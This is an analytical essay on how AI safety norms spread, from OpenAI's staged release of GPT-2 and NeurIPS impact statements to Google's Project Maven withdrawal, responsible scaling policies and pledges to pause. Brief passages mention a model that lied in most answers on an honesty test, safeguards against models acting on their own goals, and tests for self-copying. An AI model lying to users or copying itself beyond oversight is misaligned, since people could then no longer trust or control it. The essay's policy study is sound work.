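OpenAI's Charter, published two months later, predicted that safety concerns would lead the lab to publish less. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on interviews with the people involved, reports that no other prominent lab was saying this publicly at the time.

### GPT-2 in four instalments

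OpenAI acted on the idea on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose on almost any subject, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. It therefore withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and released only a much smaller version.

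In May OpenAI began calling this a "staged release", meaning it would publish larger versions in steps while watching for misuse. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

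Staff had become worried by playing with the model. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that he had sat in an airport generating false stories about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and had been shocked at how good they were. The decision was also partly symbolic, because he and others thought that researchers wouldn't be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publishing habits while doing so would still seem "like a big joke". They also wanted to act before Google, whose researchers had just described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting application.

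Brundage had moved to OpenAI by then and was heavily involved in the decision, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who all helped found Anthropic two years later, were among those who wrote the February announcement. The outsiders' idea therefore reached OpenAI through people who already agreed with it, including Brundage, who had led the outsiders' report.

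OpenAI wasn't selling its models, so the decision didn't reduce its revenue, but the lab lost some standing among researchers. Many accused it of seeking publicity. One pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points, and added sarcastically, "So it's dangerous now."

Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took the worry more seriously. He estimated that training a copy would take 80 graphics chips about a month and cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. A government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but many people who might build defences could not. But withholding the model did give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, and Howard said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

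### What the monitoring found

OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse and sharing the larger models with selected researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no one who seemed able to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

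The outside partners had more worrying results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the half-sized one 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The small gap between the two largest models made the lab more willing to release the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and showed that they could produce propaganda for each ideology.

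OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but said this wasn't good enough to use alone. If a machine wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 posts, and the detector misclassified 5% of the machine posts and 5% of the human ones, it would catch 95 machine posts but also flag 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be written by people.

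It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Comparable models were freely available by September, and OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse in November, so the fears were probably premature. Clark came close to conceding this in a 2024 essay, quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), where he wrote that people who worry about AI have "a poor record" of predicting when a danger will arrive and how large and severe it will be. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

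### Who went along with OpenAI

A delay by one lab achieves little if others publish the same thing. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept malicious users from getting a model like the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months, and he calls it a partial success.

The first serious threat came in June, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and planned to publish his version. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use it, but Leahy still intended to go ahead. A MIRI researcher from outside the lab then changed his mind. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that future systems would be far more dangerous and that labs needed to be able to take their time over a release without others undercutting them. Leahy kept his model private for the sake of that norm. His copy later turned out to be much weaker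 than he had thought, so the decision probably prevented no harm.

Two graduate students at Brown University did publish a full-sized copy in August. One of them, Vanya Cohen, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding such models did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying them. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Both teams had trained their models on Google's cloud service, as Leahy had. Shevlane found that Google gave the students the computing power for free, apparently because each successful copy advertised its chips.

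Several other developers also limited what they released. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially released only the smaller versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and gave the largest to researchers who asked for it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute and had long argued against Bostrom, applauded OpenAI's intentions but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 said they were following OpenAI's lead, though AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but not the model itself.

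Google, Microsoft and Facebook matter more to the dispute between the frontier view and the outsider view, because none of them was founded out of fear of AGI. Google withheld a chatbot in January 2020, saying it was still working on safety and bias, and Microsoft soon withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model. Facebook had already withheld a poker-playing program that could have helped people cheat online.

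OpenAI's example may not explain all of this. The claim that Microsoft and Nvidia held back because of worries about text generation comes from an OpenAI employee, who had reason to think well of his lab's influence. Shevlane could not get interviews with researchers at the large companies. Those companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep expensive models private. If OpenAI did influence them, the frontier view deserves part of the credit, since they were imitating a lab that professed a safety motive. An OpenAI employee thought the lab had "changed the press dynamics", so that companies now expected bad publicity if they released such a model carelessly.

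OpenAI kept withholding models after its original reason for doing so had passed. It never published GPT-3, its next language model, but sold access to it from 2020, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues had called "central access". This let the company cut off abusive customers and charge the rest. Their report's warning about commercial secrecy had become hard to test, because withholding the model now served both safety and profit.

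Staged release never became a firm rule. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, noted that many machine learning researchers had criticised OpenAI in 2019 while people in AI policy mostly approved, and that the field had not agreed on a publication norm. In 2022 Stability AI, a British start-up, tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the company opened a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

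### A paragraph about harm in every paper

Conference organisers can change researchers' behaviour without persuading any company first. In March 2018 Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven colleagues proposed that reviewers insist every paper discuss the harms of the work as well as its benefits. They belonged to a group of younger researchers set up by the Association for Computing Machinery, and they complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work and left others to discuss the harms.

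NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, required authors in 2020 to add a statement on the "broader impact" of their work, including its ethical aspects and its consequences for society. The rule applied to authors from Google, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI, whatever their employers thought of it. Academic careers depended on publishing at such conferences, and so did the labs' ability to recruit, because good researchers wanted to work where they could publish.

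The people running the programme that year included researchers at Facebook and DeepMind, so the organisers were not all outsiders, but they were acting for the profession and not for their employers. Within a few months, FHI researchers helped by publishing a guide to writing the statements.

Most authors only had to spend an hour or two and add a few sentences, which didn't count towards the page limit. But the organisers sent ethics reviewers thirteen papers that were good enough to accept on technical grounds, and rejected four of them.

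In a 2021 paper, Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues, also at Northwestern, analysed 300 of the statements. They found that authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but that detail and confidence varied widely. Carolyn Ashurst, who had worked on the FHI guide, and three colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers. Some authors had written only that the requirement didn't apply to them, and authors were readier to discuss benefits than harms, as one would expect when people describe their own work to the reviewers who will judge it.

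NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. From 2021, authors instead filled in a checklist that included a question on whether they had discussed any negative effects on society. They could answer no if they explained why. The idea spread to other conferences, but the requirement became easier to satisfy. When ICML, another leading conference, required impact statements in 2024, it supplied a stock sentence for authors who felt that none of their work's possible consequences needed highlighting.

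Conference rules also don't cover work that nobody submits. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, and no programme committee could require it to.

### Letters, pledges and a boycott

The campaign against autonomous weapons asked companies not to supply militaries with machines that choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Human rights and arms control groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. In July 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it.

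The letter was addressed to governments and placed no obligations on its signatories. Those who signed FLI's July 2018 pledge, however, promised not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and the individual signatories included its three founders and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Signing was easier for DeepMind than for most companies, because its founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google.

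In April 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they feared that one of its new centres would develop autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Belfield reports that KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The boycotters did not need a sympathetic developer to get this response, but it is unclear whether KAIST changed its plans, since it may never have intended to develop autonomous weapons.

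### Project Maven

Google employees won a larger concession that year. In March 2018 they and the public learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, which included a promise not to build weapons or surveillance that violated international norms.

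In October Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the security approvals the contract required. It might well have lost anyway, so the full $10 billion should not be counted as revenue it gave up. Even if Google had won, the contract would have brought in at most $1 billion a year on average, compared with its parent company's annual revenue of about $137 billion. The Maven contract was far smaller, at a reported $9 million.

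Still, Google wrote the norm into its policy and gave up business to follow it, though it had not been founded to make AI safe and was not imitating a safety-motivated rival. This is the best case from these years against the strong form of the frontier view, that only a safety-minded builder can start such a change.

The evidence that outsiders caused Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is weaker. FLI's campaign had made autonomous weapons a familiar subject among AI researchers, but in their letter the employees appealed mainly to Google's reputation and its old motto, "Don't be evil". Maven analysed video for human operators and didn't choose targets itself, so the employees were objecting to more than FLI had in its letter. The work continued without Google, and the data company Palantir took over much of it.

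Protest did not become a reliable check on Google. In August 2018 employees discovered Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. In a message quoted by Belfield, two of them called organising against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Open letters from employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce that summer failed to end those companies' work for American immigration agencies.

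### The promise ends

Google kept the ban on weapons in its principles for more than six years, then removed it on 4 February 2025, along with the ban on surveillance, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He later explained that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. Under the new principles, Google would weigh each project's benefits against its risks, so employees could no longer point to a kind of work the company had ruled out.

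The following January the Defense Department gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, which threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said the agreement protected the same limits, though some legal analysts found wide loopholes in it.

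Google's staff organised again. About 250 people in its AI groups petitioned Dean to stop any deal that crossed the limits Anthropic had set, and more than 600 employees later asked the chief executive to refuse all classified work. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. But in late April Google agreed to let the department use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over the government's decisions.

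Some effects of the 2018 dispute over Project Maven lasted. Pentagon officials were reportedly reluctant to rely on Google because it had left the project and might leave another. In February 2026, Google also withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

### Scarce staff and a united profession

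In early 2020, before most of the reversals, Belfield tried to explain the activists' successes. He had a stake in the answer because he had co-authored the Malicious Use report, but he also said what might go wrong.

He attributes this partly to AI researchers having formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Such groups are most persuasive when an issue is new and confusing, when they can reach the people in charge, and when they are more united than their opponents. Nuclear scientists and strategists had influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in this way. AI researchers read the same papers, met at the same few conferences and had easy access to executives and officials.

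They were also employees whom their companies could not easily replace. Bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and on how well it can withstand the harm to itself. A technology company that loses its specialists can't keep operating with minimal staff, and one that sells to the public also has to worry about its reputation. A small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few of them belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly.

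Maven fits this account very well. The staff were valuable, largely united and good at attracting journalists, and Google had little to lose by giving in. The account explains less about GPT-2. Researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI's caution was sensible, and no one had to threaten to resign, because the people who wanted to withhold the model were already in charge of the decision. At NeurIPS, researchers submitting papers complied because they wanted to publish, and having scarce skills didn't protect them from reviewers.

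Belfield wrote that the activists could be weakened if universities trained enough new specialists to make each one less valuable, or if the profession became less united as it grew. Less unity may have contributed to the reversal at Google, where far fewer people signed the 2026 letter against classified work than the letter against Maven. A growing supply of specialists is a less convincing explanation, because companies were still paying enormous sums for the best researchers.

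The consequences of refusing the government changed more clearly. Belfield had described employees, managers and the government as each holding a veto over military AI work. In 2018 the Defense Department had no obvious way to punish Google for leaving, but by the spring of 2026 every supplier had seen it punish Anthropic. Belfield's definition of bargaining power still applies, but the party most able to penalize the others was now the government, as the customer.

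Changes in the technology probably weakened the employees' veto too. Maven needed engineers to build image recognition for drone footage, and they could refuse. By 2026 the department wanted access to general-purpose models that the companies had already built for other customers. Engineers who objected to a military use could no longer stop it by declining to work on that project. They would have had to stop improving the model altogether.

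### Where a sympathetic builder was needed

Staged release had to start with a lab that built models and was sympathetic to the idea. Brundage and colleagues could recommend that labs consider delaying publication, but they had no model of their own to delay, and it is hard to imagine Google or Facebook volunteering for the ridicule that OpenAI received. After OpenAI went first, fear of bad publicity was enough to persuade other companies, and Leahy needed only a good argument from someone he admired.

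The other two changes did not depend on a company that cared about safety. NeurIPS used its control over publication, and Google's employees used their value to the company and press attention. Google's ban on weapons lasted much longer than OpenAI's experiment or the NeurIPS statement. DeepMind's founders, who had wanted such a ban since 2014, may have helped it last until 2025. But they did not start the employees' revolt, and one of them, Hassabis, helped announce the ban's removal.

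The requests that succeeded through these pressures were also fairly small. Employees could name the contract they wanted Google to drop, and conference organisers could see whether a paper included the required paragraph. MIRI and FHI had originally asked developers to learn to control a superhuman AI before building one, and neither employees nor organisers could have enforced that as easily because it was less definite. It would also have required many of the employees to stop the work they had joined the labs to do.

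## Did norms travel further once a safety-motivated lab could adopt them first?

After Anthropic was founded in 2021, outsiders with a new norm had an obvious lab to take it to. The best norm for comparing the years before and after is that developers should tie their safeguards to what their models can do. A developer commits in advance to particular protections for each dangerous ability, and to going no further until those protections are ready. Outsiders helped design this norm, Anthropic adopted it first, and European and American lawmakers later wrote parts of it into law.

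### Safeguards decided in advance

ARC Evals, a nonprofit team in Berkeley that tested language models for dangerous abilities, described the norm in September 2023, a few months before it renamed itself METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state which abilities it could not yet handle safely, how it would test for early signs of them, and what protections they would require. The developer should also say whether it would stop improving its models if the protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments.

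If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would need safeguards that stop users from getting this help and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. It could not let anyone use the model, including its own staff, until the safeguards were in place. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the model as well as it could and build no more like it until the security improved.

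ARC Evals hoped to win over both people who expected a catastrophe and people who thought it too early to worry. Development would halt if tests found danger and continue otherwise. The Asilomar principle on risk had also let both groups agree, but it did not specify what evidence would settle their disagreement.

The team foresaw that careful developers might stop while careless ones went ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, could continue if it told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

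Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its description. Publishing first doesn't make Anthropic the norm's inventor, because ARC Evals had been advising several organisations on such policies. ARC Evals credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, who had held one of FLI's first grants before he worked at OpenAI. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky, the early critic of MIRI, for help with the framing. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, so the outsiders who shaped the norm were not clearly separate from the people building the models.

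Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. The scheme resembles the biosafety levels for laboratories, which grew out of the containment rules that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail and put off defining the higher ones. The scheme got its force from a requirement to pause if the safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence, which says the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

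### From one company's policy to the law

The British government asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies before it hosted an international AI summit in November 2023. It also published 42 recommended practices. Fifteen researchers scored the companies against these, giving two points for each practice a company clearly met and one for each it might meet. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues report in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* that Anthropic got 82% of the points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy tying safeguards to capabilities, while OpenAI and DeepMind were still preparing theirs.

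OpenAI published its version that December, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a second summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The signatories included Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai. Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

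The table compares this norm with Google's ban on weapons work, the best case from before 2021.

| | Google's ban on weapons work | Safeguards tied to dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced | FLI in 2015, Google's employees in 2018 | ARC Evals in 2023 |
| Endorsed | DeepMind and the head of Google's AI research, 2018 | The companies that signed at Seoul, 2024 |
| Written into policy | Google, 2018 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023; Google DeepMind, 2024; Meta and xAI, 2025 |
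| Followed at a cost | Google gave up Project Maven | Anthropic added safeguards in 2025, at a cost it called reasonable |
| Legal backing | None | European Union, California and New York |
| First major retreat | Google dropped the ban in 2025 | OpenAI loosened its policy in 2025; Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026 |

The newer norm reached more companies. Meta is the most informative case, since it had no safety-minded founders and wrote no policy after its head of AI endorsed the Asilomar Principles. This time it wrote one, but it could copy three rivals' policies and had promised several governments that it would write one, so either could explain the change.

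Governments then gave these norms legal backing. Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

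These laws keep a developer at the policy level even if it would rather drop the norm. Nothing similar held Google to its ban on weapons. But the companies still write most of the rules themselves. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that SB 53's highest penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic was then earning at a rate of almost $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour.

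Gallagher, drawing on the work of a watchdog called the Midas Project, also found a weakness in how Anthropic complied with SB 53, which the company had endorsed. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much less detailed document to meet its requirements, so the law did not cover the detailed promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Did companies keep their promises?

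The most systematic check on compliance covers an earlier set of promises, eight commitments on AI that the White House persuaded seven companies to make in July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

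The average score was 53%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the others, scored lowest with 13%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Each of these four was one question ahead of the next, so having safety-minded founders made little visible difference among the largest developers.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to copy it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits the company scores they report.

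A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had acted. The company may still have done so, since there can be good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Some high scores are also misleading, because companies that made no images or audio automatically passed the questions on labelling them. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether they changed companies' conduct.

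Gallagher's cases bear more directly on safeguards tied to capabilities. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing software. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a coding model as highly capable at cyberattacks. Gallagher argues that its policy then called for safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it had no reliable way to measure.

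OpenAI may have been right about its own wording, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide. Unlike the Asilomar Principles, the newer policies are specific enough that a company can be accused of breaking them, but the company still decides whether it did.

### The promise to pause

By mid-2026 the most demanding part of the norm, the pledge to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, was disappearing. FLI's *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped it. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic ranked first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and DeepMind with 2.01.

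FLI campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share FLI's fears. A different panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' policies.

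OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections. Anthropic dropped its promise ten months later, so its retreat can't have started the trend, though one reviewer blamed it for undermining such policies "across the board". If every company makes its caution depend on its rivals' caution, no company has to be the first to stop.

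Anthropic's revisions show how the promise became harder to keep. After the first year, Anthropic admitted to small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it applied that level's safeguards for the first time, mainly to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

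Then in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the promise to pause and replaces many fixed requirements with public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding". It also adds regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

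Anthropic gave three reasons: the political climate had turned against regulation, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build without government help, and tests often didn't show whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

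Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another, less comfortable reason for it. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a very damaging slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His argument is serious, because people are tempted to misread evidence that would trigger a rule with severe consequences. But another response would be to keep the rule and have someone else assess the evidence.

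People dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that the policy could easily be taken as a binding promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the new policy answered that the old text read as unconditional and that Anthropic's staff had never described it to him as anything else. The impression matters more than the policy's actual terms for the norm's influence on other companies, because rivals could have felt pressure to match the apparent promise.

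The revisions after February were smaller, and some tightened the policy. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the power to approve outside reviewers to a trust that helps choose its directors. In October it reported that it was almost three months early in meeting a goal for testing its defences against misuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to publish proposals on the speed of AI research.

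Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is a stronger candidate for the top level of uptake than anything its written policy produced. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

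No safety threshold required Anthropic to delay training its latest model. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and he could end it at his own discretion. Investors don't seem to have thought it would be expensive. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though they may have risen for other reasons.

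### A ban without a lab behind it

Outsiders continued to promote norms that no leading lab had adopted. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely.

Politicians, researchers and religious leaders signed. By June 2026, six Anthropic staff, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI had also signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Among the leaders of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Peng Zhang, the head of Z.ai, signed. His company went on building AI and had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

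The campaign kept finding allies outside the industry. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI and others published in March 2026, won support from trade unions, teachers and Christian groups. That September, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this on FLI's behalf but said the situation needed practical solutions. Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, gave FLI's response to a joint statement by heads of state. He asked for immediate limits on companies' use of AI to build better AI, a narrower demand than a ban on superintelligence. Others, including Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, still wanted the full ban.

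Company leaders gave only qualified support to a pause. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI's index criticizes them all for wanting rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to develop the next one, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic had set itself.

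On the four-level scale, outsiders had voiced the ban and won wide endorsement for it, but no leading developer had made it policy. The norm that a lab adopted went much further, which fits the frontier view, but the comparison is unfair because the two norms require very different things. A company can test its models and add safeguards while continuing to sell them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading labs from building what several of them exist to build. A safety-motivated lab has as much to lose from that as any other.

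### Would the change have come without Anthropic?

Between Google's departure from Maven and the Seoul summit, ChatGPT also made AI a subject for heads of government, who could pressure companies in ways that FLI and FHI never could. The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published their first ones that month. That timing points to the governments' deadline at least as strongly as to Anthropic's example.

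The models had also changed. By 2023 researchers could ask a chatbot about making a virus and judge its answers, so it was possible to write a rule about the results. Companies had far more money to spend on following it. DeepMind and OpenAI each began with a handful of safety researchers, fewer than Anthropic moved to safety work in a single reorganisation in 2026.

The outsiders' earlier work is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because Anthropic was partly a product of it. Christiano, Karnofsky and Amodei had all discussed AI risk with MIRI or FLI before 2016. Without those discussions, Anthropic and the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted might never have existed.

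The best case for Anthropic's influence starts with timing. Of the six companies the British government asked, only Anthropic had a finished policy. OpenAI and DeepMind then published policies with the same basic structure. Anthropic says they followed "within a few months", though DeepMind took eight. Anthropic's policy also gave lawmakers something to copy. Gallagher thinks the resulting laws are weak but agrees that lawmakers built them around the companies' voluntary frameworks.

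Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way the company's example could spread. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies that lost out. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible. It relies on the same scarcity of skilled staff that gave Google's employees their power in 2018. An outside institute can't use this mechanism because it doesn't compete with the labs for engineers.

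The best argument that having a safety-motivated lab did not help norms travel further is that, without Anthropic, ARC Evals could have taken responsible scaling to OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI had already let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two months before Anthropic's policy, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon promised in the White House commitments to test their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and for the ability to copy themselves. Politicians in Britain and California were already discussing responsible scaling when ARC Evals published its description, and OpenAI and DeepMind were drafting their own policies a month later.

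That probably would have happened, perhaps a year later and with a weaker promise to pause or none at all. It would still have supported the general form of the frontier view, because DeepMind and OpenAI also had founders who said they feared AGI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wrote their policies only after Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had written theirs. Since 2021, no leading developer without such founders has been the first to adopt a safety norm.
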